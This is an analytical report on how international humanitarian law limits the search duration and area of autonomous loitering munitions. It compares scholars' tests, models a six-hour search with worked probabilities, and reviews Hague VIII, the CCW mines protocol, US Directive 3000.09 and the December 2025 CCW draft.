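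Jonathan Kwik, who published a book in 2024 on the lawful use of autonomous weapons, thinks much of the dispute over their legality comes from different ideas of how much one attack can include. On the narrowest reading, every shot is a separate attack, which he says would essentially rule these weapons out.

In the six-hour example, an order to destroy the four armoured vehicles in the wood is an attack with a recognisable target. An order to destroy any armoured vehicle that enters an area of 20 square km before 14:00 is closer to a standing instruction. If the four vehicles leave at 09:30 and others drive in at noon, the munition may strike a vehicle that no person has judged. Under Moyes's test, this would count against the attack even if the new vehicles were enemy tanks.

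Brehm has another objection that doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone who decides at the time of the attack can still spare a person who fits the description of a valid target. Committing in advance removes that discretion, and Brehm considers it unacceptable to give it up to an algorithm. Her main concern is weapons that target people. She accepts that attacks on objects may be justifiable in limited circumstances, though nobody has yet defined those circumstances.

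### Distance in time and distance in space

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, treats control as a combination of measures. Users can restrict the weapon's targets, duration, area and effects, or provide a way to switch it off. They can also control the environment, for example by keeping civilians out, and supervise the weapon and intervene. Together, these measures must give the user "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack and the ability to limit them.

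One measure can partly make up for the lack of another. Having an operator watch the video, for instance, may justify a longer search. In the six-hour example, nobody watches the video and civilians can come and go, so the limits on the weapon must be enough on their own.

The 2021 SIPRI study treats time and geography as separate questions: how far in advance, and from how far away, people may make the assessments that IHL requires. According to Sari, the study also leaves unanswered how long an assessment stays valid after activation and whether someone has to keep it current.

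Area and duration are better limited separately. A rule that limited only the area multiplied by the duration would treat a search of 20 square km for six hours like a search of 240 square km for half an hour, because both come to 120. By the end of the six-hour search, the officer would be relying on old information about ground that analysts had studied closely, so new pictures would help. In the half-hour search, the information would be recent, but the analysts would have had only a twelfth of the time for each square km, so more analysts would be needed.

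Kwik and the Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the necessary control depends on the context. In a 2020 book that Sari cites, Amoroso also proposes one of the few limits that directly concern loitering. He argues that planners can settle proportionality in advance only for weapons that cannot loiter and are used in deliberate missions, meaning planned strikes on known targets. This would exclude any loitering munition, whether it waits over an area for 20 minutes or all day.

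A test based on context can fit very different situations, but two officers may read the same situation differently. Sari similarly criticizes the phrase "context-appropriate" in the debate among states, calling it an "empty shell" until states say which tasks a machine may perform and under what conditions.

### Instructions for a time when nobody can intervene

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) compares the decision to use an autonomous weapon with an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders and experts work out beforehand what a weapon may do when human attention would be of little use. This may be because events move too fast, as when a missile is approaching a ship, or too slowly, as when an uncrewed vessel crosses a deep ocean at a few knots.

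To write a responsible directive, people would need to know the weapon well from its development, training and trials. Simulations could slow down a split-second engagement so that people can consider each step, or speed up a long patrol so that they don't lose concentration. At 100 times normal speed, the six-hour search would take less than four minutes, so the officer could watch dozens of simulated searches in an afternoon and see how often the munition encounters an excavator after the armoured vehicles have left.

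Devitt describes a method without setting operational limits, so a directive could allow a search of six hours or six days. But her account of moral responsibility suggests a limit, because people are responsible for a decision only if they could reasonably foresee its consequences. If a search lasts so long that its results are unforeseeable, the commander may not be morally responsible for a particular strike. Commanders should not be able to reduce their responsibility by ordering longer searches, so they have to be held responsible for allowing a search whose results they knew they could not foresee.

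The medical comparison has weaknesses. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas the people near a target have not agreed to the strike. A doctor who meets a situation that the patient never considered can interpret the directive or ask the family, but a munition searching alone applies its instructions to whatever fits the target profile. A care directive also records wishes, which often last for years, while a targeting judgment depends on facts that can change within an hour.

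### What a reasonable commander would do

More permissive scholars deny that a person must judge each target separately. They hold, in various forms, that the law requires a reasonable judgment based on available information, not certainty. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that people will still make the subjective decisions about civilian harm, military advantage and doubt, but earlier, and that the decisive moment is when a commander orders the weapon into battle. Whether that order is reasonable depends on, among other things, how many relevant features of the situation the weapon can assess, how accurately it assesses them, and how fast the environment changes.

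Schmitt and Thurnher consider loiter time. They write that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a weapon whose settings rely on an outdated pattern of life. Their list of factors doesn't include the size of the search area.

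Another proposal is for people to program a limit on civilian harm for each type of target. During intense fighting, for example, a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable. But the military value of destroying a tank changes with the situation, so the limit must be either very cautious or adjustable. If nobody can adjust it during a six-hour search, the officer has to set a limit that would be acceptable even at the point in the search when destroying a tank is least valuable.

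In his Lieber Institute article, Trumbull also asks attackers to make reasonable, good-faith assessments based on what they know or should know. But he insists that the legal obligations apply to people, who cannot delegate them to machines. So that people can still make these assessments, he wants commanders to set limits on time and area that suit the weapon and the place.

According to Sari, William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, regards Article 57 as "agnostic" about whether a human or a machine takes the precautions. On that reading, a machine that could make all the required assessments could search for a week, because its assessments would always be current. But Boothby wrote in 2016 that autonomous attack decisions were unlikely to comply with the law for the foreseeable future, except in unusual battle spaces without civilians. For today's munitions, his view therefore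 has much the same practical result as the ICRC's.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

States set different standards for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway's military manual requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". Under the British manual, a possible civilian gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. An ICRC commentary is stricter, saying attackers must seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. Sari thinks no single threshold can be right, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

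The six-hour example shows what the Norwegian standard could mean for a search. Suppose there is a 61% chance that the four armoured vehicles are still in the area at 08:00, as in the dwell-time model, and that they stay if they are. No others arrive. The density of false targets and the munition's recognition rates are the same as in the earlier examples, and traffic replaces all the false targets between its hourly passes. The formula for competing real and false targets then gives these results:

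| Length of search | Hits an armoured vehicle | Hits a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| Six hours | 57% | 31% | 12% |

The last five hours add 2 percentage points to the chance of success and 20 points to the chance of a wrongful attack, because the munition would very probably have found the armoured vehicles on its first pass if they were in the area. If it hasn't attacked anything by 09:00, the chance that they are there has fallen from 61% to about 6%. The share of strikes that would hit an armoured vehicle falls from 84% in the first hour to about 24% in the second.

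A reasonable officer who worked this out before launch would end the search after an hour, unless other enemy vehicles were likely to arrive. But the six-hour order could still pass the Norwegian standard if the officer judged it as a whole, since about 65% of all strikes would hit an armoured vehicle. If the officer judged each hour separately, only the first would pass. How strict the reasonable-commander test is therefore depends on how much of the search the commander judges at once.

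### Are earlier decisions better decisions?

Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) defends decisions made in advance. It argues that the decision to kill is made by the people who determine what kinds of individuals and objects an autonomous weapon will attack, not by the weapon. They usually decide before the fighting, when they have time to compare options and consult others, whereas soldiers in combat decide quickly and under stress.

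Heller therefore opposes requiring constant human control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons, wants a person to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Heller replies that people who supervise machines tend to trust them too much or too little. In 1988, for example, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from the ship's combat system that the plane was climbing.

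Heller proposes "meaningful human certification" instead of control. People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. He argues that a longer loiter time is a reason not to insist on supervision, because it requires even more attention from the supervisor. He admits that autonomous weapons will have difficulty with proportionality in some environments, but doubts that soldiers would do better there.

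The strikes described earlier support only part of this argument. The Kabul strike shows the kind of bias Heller has in mind, but the staff who reviewed the Minab site were not rushed by combat and still left the outdated label in place. A decision made calmly can go out of date as fast as one made in a hurry. Certification can establish how well a munition recognises tanks, but not whether a tank will be parked beside a clinic at 13:00.

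### Who chooses the target when a person sets only the profile?

Sari asks which parts of target verification people have completed by the time they activate the weapon. He divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the right one. With a weapon like the Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars, as a category, are lawful targets and set how closely an object must match. The weapon does most of the rest, including selecting the object to strike.

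How much this matters depends on the profile. The Harpy recognises a radar by its hostile emission, the feature that defines the category. Sari compares it with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that uses a camera and learned visual features. This weapon would search an area for mobile air defences and artillery, then rank what it finds. A shape in an image is only a sign that an object is an artillery piece, so the weapon applies the earlier human decision less directly.

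In standard use, the operator of a SPICE-250 assigns a target to each munition before release. The manufacturer says that users set their own rules on whether the munition may attack another object if it can't find that target. On some missions, the weapon can therefore select a target itself instead of striking the one the operator chose.

Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target at activation, because no particular object has been chosen yet. The proportionality assessment has to wait for the same reason. Shortening the search from nine hours to one minute would not change this, because the object would still be unknown at the start. An attacker also cannot classify the whole search area instead of a particular object. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to assess the lawfulness of attacks by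 the character of the zones where they took place.

Sari therefore criticises the ICRC's view that only people may make the legal determinations and that they must do so before activation. He argues that if both were true, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe. He would allow a machine to carry out the whole duty of verification if it met the required standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. Where people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence, they would normally have to do so.

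The ICRC could reply that it doesn't matter which object the weapon selects if every object it might select is lawful to attack. If only enemy warships in an area emit the signals in the weapon's library, the user has in effect approved a strike on any of them. This reply is convincing for a short search of a well-surveyed sea, but much less so for a village with excavators, where the weapon might select something that is unlawful to attack.

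People who use ordinary missiles and shells also act on information that ages before impact. Heller notes that civilians can come and go during a cruise missile's flight of up to 15 minutes, and Trumbull makes a similar point about long-range weapons in general. The delay can be much longer for the air-launched missile that Schmitt and Thurnher mention, which has a range of up to 2,000 miles (3,200 km) and would take about four hours to fly that far at 800 km/h. The usual reply is that the missile's user chose a specific target and place. Planners can study that place closely, estimate who will be there at the time of impact, and choose another hour if necessary. The user of a munition that searches for four hours also relies on old information, but doesn't know where the strike will happen. The comparison shows that delay alone cannot make an attack unlawful, but it doesn't show that choosing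 a target profile is as good as choosing a specific target.

### Four deployments

Four cases show where these tests give different results. In all four, nobody supervises the weapon after activation. None of the scholars has ruled on these cases, so the results are inferred from their criteria.

In the first case, a munition searches for enemy warships' radars over open sea for 30 minutes. A freighter at 28 km/h can cover only 14 km in that time, so the user can check the surrounding water before launch. The munition's target library has to exclude the navigation radars that merchant ships carry. If it does, and no civilian ships are nearby, the user can expect little civilian harm.

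In the second case, the same munition searches a populated coast for nine hours. A military radar remains a lawful type of target all day, and the weapon recognises it as well as it did at sea. But the enemy may park a mobile radar beside a block of flats, and the number of people at home will change between morning and evening. A seeker that detects only radar signals cannot detect people near the radar, so the weapon can't carry out an instruction to break off if civilians are present.

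The third case is the six-hour search for armoured vehicles. In the fourth, a munition searches for military vehicles over a city for 24 hours. If the city has ten false targets per square km and the munition attacks one in ten of those it encounters, searching a single square km with no real target in it carries a 63% chance of a wrongful attack. The search also lasts through a full day of traffic, school and work.

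| Test | Radars, open sea, 30 minutes | Radars, populated coast, 9 hours | Armoured vehicles, 20 square km, 6 hours | Military vehicles, city, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual attack (Moyes and Roff) | Passes as part of one planned operation | Fails as a single attack | Covers the four vehicles seen, but not later arrivals | Fails |
| Combined controls (Boulanin and colleagues) | Passes | Fails without supervision | Doubtful | Fails |
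| Proportionality settled in advance (Amoroso) | Fails because the weapon loiters, though little harm is likely | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Advance directive (Devitt) | Passes if users have rehearsed it | Doubtful, since harm near the radar is hard to foresee | Possible with an early cut-off | Fails |
| Reasonable commander (Schmitt and Thurnher, Trumbull) | Passes | Doubtful, and weaker with each hour | Passes for about an hour | Fails |
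| Certification (Heller) | Passes | Depends on whether soldiers would do better | Depends on whether soldiers would do better | Same test, very hard to meet |
| Verification of the specific target (Sari) | The weapon can complete it | The weapon can verify the radar but not assess the harm | Doubtful with a simple heat profile | Fails with such a profile |

The permissive and restrictive scholars agree more about these cases than about theory. Almost all the tests would allow the half-hour search at sea, and few if any would allow the 24-hour search of the city with a munition that only matches a profile. But the scholars' different reasons could lead them to disagree about future weapons. If a munition could recognise bystanders and weigh the harm to them, Boothby, Heller and Sari might allow it to search the city, whereas Moyes would still object that no person had judged the target.

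The coast is the hardest case because judgments about what the munition will hit and who will be nearby go out of date at different speeds. The nine-hour search would be allowed if the only requirement were that the munition hit a military radar, but not if the people near the radar also had to be considered. Limiting the search to an hour when few people are about would help. Excluding the towns would too, but the enemy may well keep its radars in them.

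### Does control end at a threshold or weaken by degrees?

Under Moyes's and Amoroso's tests, the earlier decision no longer covers a strike that falls outside the limits of the attack or comes from a weapon that can loiter. Such a strike would then be wrong even if it destroyed a tank and harmed nobody. Fixed limits like these are easy to teach and to check afterwards, but they can seem arbitrary. If an attack's time limit is 09:00, the facts on the ground may be the same at 08:59 and 09:01.

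Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the decision becomes less reasonable as time passes. The models of elapsed time fit this view, since a picture doesn't stop being useful at any particular minute. On this view, a commander could accept a longer search for a missile launcher that threatens a city than for a supply truck. The drawback is that commanders would be weighing the risk to civilians against their own military needs, and investigators would later have to reconstruct what the commanders knew.

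The two answers can be combined, because the officer still has to choose when the weapon switches off. Proportionality already works this way, since civilian harm is a matter of degree but an attack is either excessive or not. Suppose the officer requires that more than half of any strikes in each hour would hit an armoured vehicle. In the six-hour example, where the vehicles stay for two hours on average, this standard allows one hour of searching. If they stayed for ten hours on average, it would allow two. Because the same standard produces different time limits in different places, a fixed limit for all searches would be too strict in some and too lenient in others.

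Brehm's objection and Sari's analysis do not fit on such a scale, because a shorter search makes mistakes less likely but the person who ordered it still hasn't considered the particular object that the munition strikes. For Sari, a sufficiently capable machine could assess the object instead. Brehm would want a person to be able to decide against the strike, which is possible only if someone can still see the target and stop the weapon.

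## Can the judgment be renewed while the weapon is searching?

The officer in the six-hour example makes one judgment, at 08:00, and the munition acts on it until 14:00. Armed forces could instead renew the judgment during the search. An operator could watch the munition's video and stop a strike, or the munition could switch itself off unless someone renewed its authorisation. Staff could send the munition updated exclusion zones, and designers could add sensors that check for civilians just before a strike.

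| Method | What it refreshes | Who judges | What happens if the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | The view of the target and its surroundings | The operator | The search continues unwatched, unless designers made the munition stop |
| Lapsing authorisation | The whole judgment, at each renewal | An officer with new pictures | The munition searches until the current period ends, then stops |
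| Exclusion zones | The map of places it may not strike | Staff who collect reports on civilians | The last zones received stay in force and go out of date |
| Onboard check | The picture of the spot, seconds before the strike | Software, under rules that people set before launch | The check still works, but nobody can overrule it |

Armed forces want these weapons partly for places where radio links fail, as they can under jamming. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for autonomous systems, notes that a military system may operate without communications and act faster than a commander can intervene.

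### Watching and vetoing

Live supervision is already common. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC wrote that almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by an operator who can intervene. In the summary it added in March 2026, it wrote only that this is "often" the case. Many of these weapons, including guns and other systems that shoot down incoming missiles, stay in one place. A ship's crew is close to its guns, but the operator of a loitering munition may be 100 km away from it and depend on a radio link.

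A loitering munition searches slowly enough to leave time for supervision. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may have to work at human speed, and that people's earlier input cannot replace control during use. A munition could, for example, circle when it finds a match, send a picture and wait one minute for a veto. Fewer than 1% of vehicles that stay for two hours on average would leave during that minute, compared with almost 10% of missile launchers that stay for ten minutes on average.

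Alerting the operator only when there is a match also saves the operator's time. At the search speed and error rate of the earlier examples, a munition would mistake a false target for a real one once every five hours on average. An operator with 50 of these munitions would get about ten false alarms an hour, plus an alert for each real target.

But alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. While the operator spends a minute looking at one, there is a 15% chance that another false alarm comes in. If the operator misses it, the strike goes ahead, because a supervised munition needs no approval. The strike also goes ahead if the enemy jams the link, because the munition can't receive a veto. Designers could make the munition wait for a person's approval, but then it would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

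### An authorisation that runs out

With an authorisation that expires, the munition stops searching unless someone renews it. The US directive on autonomy in weapons has included a similar rule. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes its requirement that a weapon unable to finish in the time its commander intended end the engagement or seek further input from an operator.

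Suppose someone renews the judgment every 30 minutes by checking the spot beside the armoured vehicles, and withdraws the authorisation if people are there. In the occupancy model, the chance that the spot is occupied restarts from zero after each clear check and rises to about 4% just before the next one. Without checks, it reaches 19% after six hours. The average over the six hours is 2.3% with checks and 13.7% without them.

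The right interval between checks depends on the place. Beside the busy shop, where people come and go ten times as often, the chance reaches 18% after 30 minutes, so keeping it to about 4% would require a check every three minutes. Each check also needs a new picture. If an officer renews the authorisation for the wood at 10:00 using a picture from 09:50, the chance reaches 5.7% by 10:30.

If the enemy starts jamming at 10:05, a munition whose authorisation was renewed at 10:00 stops at 10:30. The enemy could therefore stop every munition in the area by jamming, which is a strong military objection to this method. How much the attacker loses depends on whether new targets keep arriving. In the earlier calculation with no new arrivals, stopping after one hour instead of six barely reduced hits on armoured vehicles and avoided about two thirds of the wrongful strikes.

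### Thirty-six seconds per decision

Suppose one operator has to renew the authorisations of 50 munitions every 30 minutes. The operator has 36 seconds for each decision and makes 600 decisions in six hours, without breaks. If one munition needs five minutes of attention, the other 49 get about 31 seconds each.

If each munition searches its own 20 square km, the operator would have to look at nearly nine squares of 250 m by 250 m every second. Suppose carefully examining pictures of 20 square km takes half an hour and, as in the earlier search formula, gives at least a 63% chance of noticing a visible group of people. With only 36 seconds to look, the chance would be about 2%. The 4% figure in the recheck example assumes that each check finds everyone on the spot, so it would not apply to these renewals.

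An operator under this pressure may start renewing authorisations by habit. The records would then show a human decision from the last half hour, although nobody had really reassessed the area. Something similar happened with the repeated reviews of the Minab school.

The workload depends more on the number of separate areas and how fast they change than on the number of munitions. If all 50 munitions search the same 20 square km, one examination can cover them all. If they search 50 different areas, each needing a five-minute decision every 30 minutes, one operator can handle six areas and the force needs nine operators. An area that needs a check every three minutes would need two operators alone.

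### Sending new exclusion zones

Exclusion zones let the munition keep searching while staff close off the places where they know civilians are. In the earlier example, shelling at 10:00 drove people into the wood. If staff learn this at 10:15, they could send the munition a zone with a radius of 300 m around the shelter. This would close 0.28 square km, or 1.4% of the search area. Staff can combine drone pictures with reports from people on the ground, and they need to act only when something changes.

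Zones work less well for people on the move. A group walking at 5 km/h can be 2.5 km away after half an hour. A zone certain to contain them for that long would have to cover 19.6 square km, almost the whole search area. With an update every five minutes, 0.55 square km would be enough. Zones are therefore better suited to shelters, schools and camps than to a column of refugees on a road.

If jamming blocks the updates, the munition could enlarge each zone by the distance people might have walked since the last update. The zones would eventually cover the whole area and end the search, much as an expiring authorisation would. If false satellite navigation signals shift the munition's estimate of its own position by 600 m, a zone with a radius of 300 m will no longer protect any of the ground that staff meant to close.

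Zones also protect only the people whom someone has noticed and reported.

### The case for checking on board

The strongest argument for onboard checks is that they use current information. By 13:00, the pictures behind the officer's decision are six hours old, but the munition's camera shows the wood as it is now. A family that arrived at 11:00 cannot be in the officer's pictures but may be clearly visible to the camera. If the munition checks ten seconds before impact, the chance that someone arrives at an empty spot after the check is only about 0.03%. An onboard check also needs no radio link and takes none of the operator's 36 seconds.

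Jensen holds that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack in response to evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. He also argues that the ability to loiter gives such weapons more time to collect information, which allows more careful decisions about targets. Heller expects that better sensors and AI will let autonomous weapons follow the law more closely than soldiers do.

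An imperfect onboard check can still be useful. If it can only cancel strikes, it cannot add any that the officer did not already authorise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction and hold these weapons to the wrong standard. An onboard check should be compared with the officer's old judgment, which would otherwise decide the strike, rather than with a sensor that never misses anyone.

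The more people the check misses, the less it helps. The table shows the share of strikes that would go ahead with someone present, assuming that the sensor never raises a false alarm and that the 30-minute rechecks find everyone.

| Chance that the sensor detects people who are there | After six hours without a recheck | Just before the next 30-minute recheck |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 19% | 4.4% |
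| 50% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

A sensor that detects people 80% of the time would therefore do about as well as a perfect recheck every half hour, and using both would be much safer than using either alone.

These detection rates are assumptions, not test results. According to the ICRC, the user needs to know how the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures might affect the sensors. A test on people standing in an open field would be a poor guide to detection in a wood, where leaves can hide people from both ordinary and heat cameras. On a hot afternoon, the ground may be as warm as a human body, which makes people harder to pick out with a heat camera. People hiding from an attack also tend to choose places where they are hard to see, so the sensor may perform worst during a real attack.

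The check could increase the danger if it encourages officers to take more risks. Suppose an officer would allow only a half-hour search without a sensor, but a six-hour search with one that detects people half the time. The chance that a strike at the end of the search goes ahead with someone present would rise from 4.4% to 10.5%. The concern is realistic, since Sari expects real-time data processing to lead to autonomous targeting of more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

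### Detecting people is not weighing harm

The main reply is that an attacker has to do more than check whether people are present. The philosopher Zając divides a proportionality judgment into three parts: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the expected military advantage, and deciding whether the harm would be excessive. An onboard sensor helps only with the estimate of harm, and only partly. It may count the people beside a tank, but it won't detect those in a cellar or show how many people depend on the water pump next to the tank. It also can't show whether destroying the tank would still help the attacker.

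Designers could avoid most of the weighing by making the munition break off its attack whenever it detects a person. The officer would then be deciding in advance to give up every such strike, however valuable the target. This largely answers the objection for the people the sensor detects, but not for those it misses or for indirect harm. The enemy could also protect a tank from the munition by parking it in a busy street.

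A commander might want an exception for a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city. The munition would then need a preset limit on civilian harm, which, as already described, can go out of date during the search. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS, warns that armed forces are increasingly turning complex legal and ethical judgments into numeric thresholds. The note is about AI systems that support human decisions, where a person can still reject the number, whereas a munition searching alone would apply it.

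The ICRC holds that technical features, such as self-deactivation mechanisms and sensor-based fuses, do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. It includes features that engineers may develop in future, which would cover a civilian detector. It wants designers to make sure that the user can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this must have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

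That backup is hard to build. In the earlier radar example, the munition's purpose ended once the aircraft it was protecting had returned, which its sensor could not detect. If the munition lost its link, it would need a timer, and someone would have to set that timer before launch by predicting when the aircraft would return.

Onboard checks can still be useful under the ICRC's position. A detector is a poor substitute for a person's judgment but a valuable addition to it, because it could reduce the harm from a strike that the person has judged properly.

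Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even with better sensors. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against such weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do.

### Learning about the weapon during an operation

Users also have to update what they know about the weapon itself, because it may behave differently in the field than it did in tests. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, has proposed a standard of "dynamic diligence", under which commanders keep assessing an autonomous weapon and adjusting its limits instead of relying on a single approval. In the six-hour search, users would monitor the munition and shorten or narrow the search if the results were worse than expected. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) discusses dynamic diligence and argues that weapons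 that learn may comply better with the law if people don't have to approve their actions in advance.

In a 2021 chapter on autonomous cyber operations, Margulies proposes four precautions: reconnaissance, coordination, repair and review. He acknowledges that existing law does not yet require this much. For a loitering munition, reconnaissance could mean collecting new pictures during the search. Coordination means using several methods that check one another, such as a second type of sensor. Margulies cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning, because readings from a single sensor led its software to force the nose down in two fatal crashes. Repair includes patching the software of computers that an operation has damaged by mistake, which has no equivalent for people killed in a strike. An independent review would come after the mission.

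Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, focuses on learning from earlier strikes. He imagines a month-long operation in which autonomous drones mistakenly kill several civilians. The drones' software misreads a pattern on traditional local clothing, but only from a particular angle, so nobody noticed the fault in testing. The drones and the region stay the same during the month, but commanders can learn about the fault from each mistake.

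Under Kwik's proposal, units would track civilian harm after each use and share their reports with one another and their superiors. If ten platoons each saw one mistaken strike, each might dismiss it as an accident, but the combined reports would show a pattern. A commander could then stop using the drones, use them only for defence away from local civilians, or launch them only after surveillance had found no local civilians in the area. Kwik considers it unreasonable to launch them merely because nobody is wearing distinctive clothing, because commanders could not yet know that the clothing was the cause.

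Kwik describes this as best practice, not binding law, and accepts that it would take staff and surveillance away from other tasks. It is meant to improve the next use of a weapon and does not require anyone to reassess a search already under way. In the six-hour example, another unit might report at 10:15 that the same model of munition has attacked excavators in a neighbouring district. If the authorisation lapses unless renewed, the officer could refuse the next renewal at 10:30. If the officer has no way to stop the munition, they can use the warning only for later launches.

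Kwik also suggests that weapons record everything their software receives and produces, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A munition that explodes on impact would probably destroy its own records, so it would have to transmit them before the strike. If the enemy was jamming the link, investigators might never learn what the sensor had detected.

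## What limits on duration and area do existing and proposed rules set?

For a few kinds of mine, treaties set the number of hours or days before the weapon must switch off. For munitions that search alone, like the one in the six-hour example, the main rules and drafts call for limits on time and area but let users choose the figures.

### One hour for a drifting sea mine

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals with automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 forbids laying them without an anchor unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines around Port Arthur in northern China, and some drifted out to sea. A Chinese delegate told the Hague conference that such mines had killed five to six hundred of his countrymen in fishing and trading boats.

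Under the one-hour limit, a fleet could still drop mines in a pursuer's path. The limit also restricted the area at risk, because a drifting mine moves only as fast as the water. In a 2-knot current (3.7 km/h), it travels 3.7 km in an hour and almost 90 km in a day. A loitering munition flying at 100 km/h could be anywhere within 100 km after an hour, so a time limit alone confines it much less.

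For other weapons, the convention's limits depend on events rather than a fixed time. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. The standard is looser for anchored mines that stay in place. States promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If nobody is watching the mines any longer, states must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

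The convention applied only in wars where every belligerent had joined it, and Russia, whose mines had helped to prompt it, never did.

### Thirty days for a scattered landmine

The 1996 mines protocol to the CCW, known as Amended Protocol II, sets longer periods for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, for example when its battery runs out. With both features, no more than one in a thousand activated mines may still work after 120 days.

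These periods were meant to stop mines from killing people long after the fighting had moved on, as they had in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan. They do little to keep a targeting judgment current. In the occupancy model of the wood, information about who is at a given spot is almost useless after a day, but a mine there can explode under whoever steps on it for another 29 days. In December 1997, more than 120 states signed a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers.

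The protocol applies the same periods to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are in a marked area monitored by military personnel and closed to civilians by a fence or other barrier. Directional mines, which throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, may be used without these measures for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers watch the area. The Hague rule is similar in that its one-hour limit starts when control ends. Both treaties set time limits for periods when nobody is controlling the weapon or keeping civilians away from it.

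The protocol sets no specific time limit for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires that, as far as feasible, they have a mechanism that stops them from working once they no longer serve their military purpose. Someone has to predict when that will be, as with the radar-hunting munition described earlier.

Manufacturers can test whether a mine meets the numerical limits. If 29 mines in a row destroy themselves within 30 days, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. Confirming the 120-day limit with the same confidence would require testing about 3,000 mines and finding none still working after 120 days.

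### What the Pentagon requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, limits both time and area but gives no figures for either. The 25 January 2023 version, which Sari still cites in 2026, requires testing to ensure that a weapon completes engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The original 2012 directive mentioned only the timeframe.

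In the six-hour example, the munition would have to stay within its 20 square km and stop searching at 14:00. Without a radio link, it could not receive permission to continue.

The requirement is meant to keep a weapon within its orders, but it doesn't limit how broad those orders can be. An officer who intends a nine-hour search of 2,000 square km around several towns complies with this clause if the munition stops on time and stays inside the boundary. The directive separately requires people to use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, so the officer still has to judge whether nine hours is too long.

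The directive is internal policy, so the US government can change it without asking another state. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, so it is unclear whether the clause on time and area will stay.

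### The draft of December 2025

States at the CCW had already agreed on a general version of these limits. The expert group's 2023 report says states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, lists measures in section III, paragraph 7, that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. Sub-paragraph B asks states to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by restricting the kinds of target and the operation's "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Sub-paragraph E asks states to reduce the likely harm to civilians by operating the weapon only within "a defined perimeter" and limiting its use to military objects.

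The six-hour example would satisfy much of this, since it has a set duration, a perimeter enclosing 20 square km, and a munition whose single warhead allows only one engagement. But a week-long search of a whole province would also have a duration and a perimeter. The requirement that people can adequately anticipate the effects could rule out that search. A firmer rule in paragraph 2 of the same section of the draft prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires.

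A limit on the number of engagements would restrict an armed drone that carries eight missiles, but it adds nothing for a munition that destroys itself in its first attack. If a unit launches 50 such munitions, and each has the 18% chance of a wrongful attack calculated earlier for an area with no real targets, the expected number of wrongful attacks is nine. The draft refers to the scale of the operation, so it could be read to cover all 50 launches together, unlike a limit that applied only to each munition.

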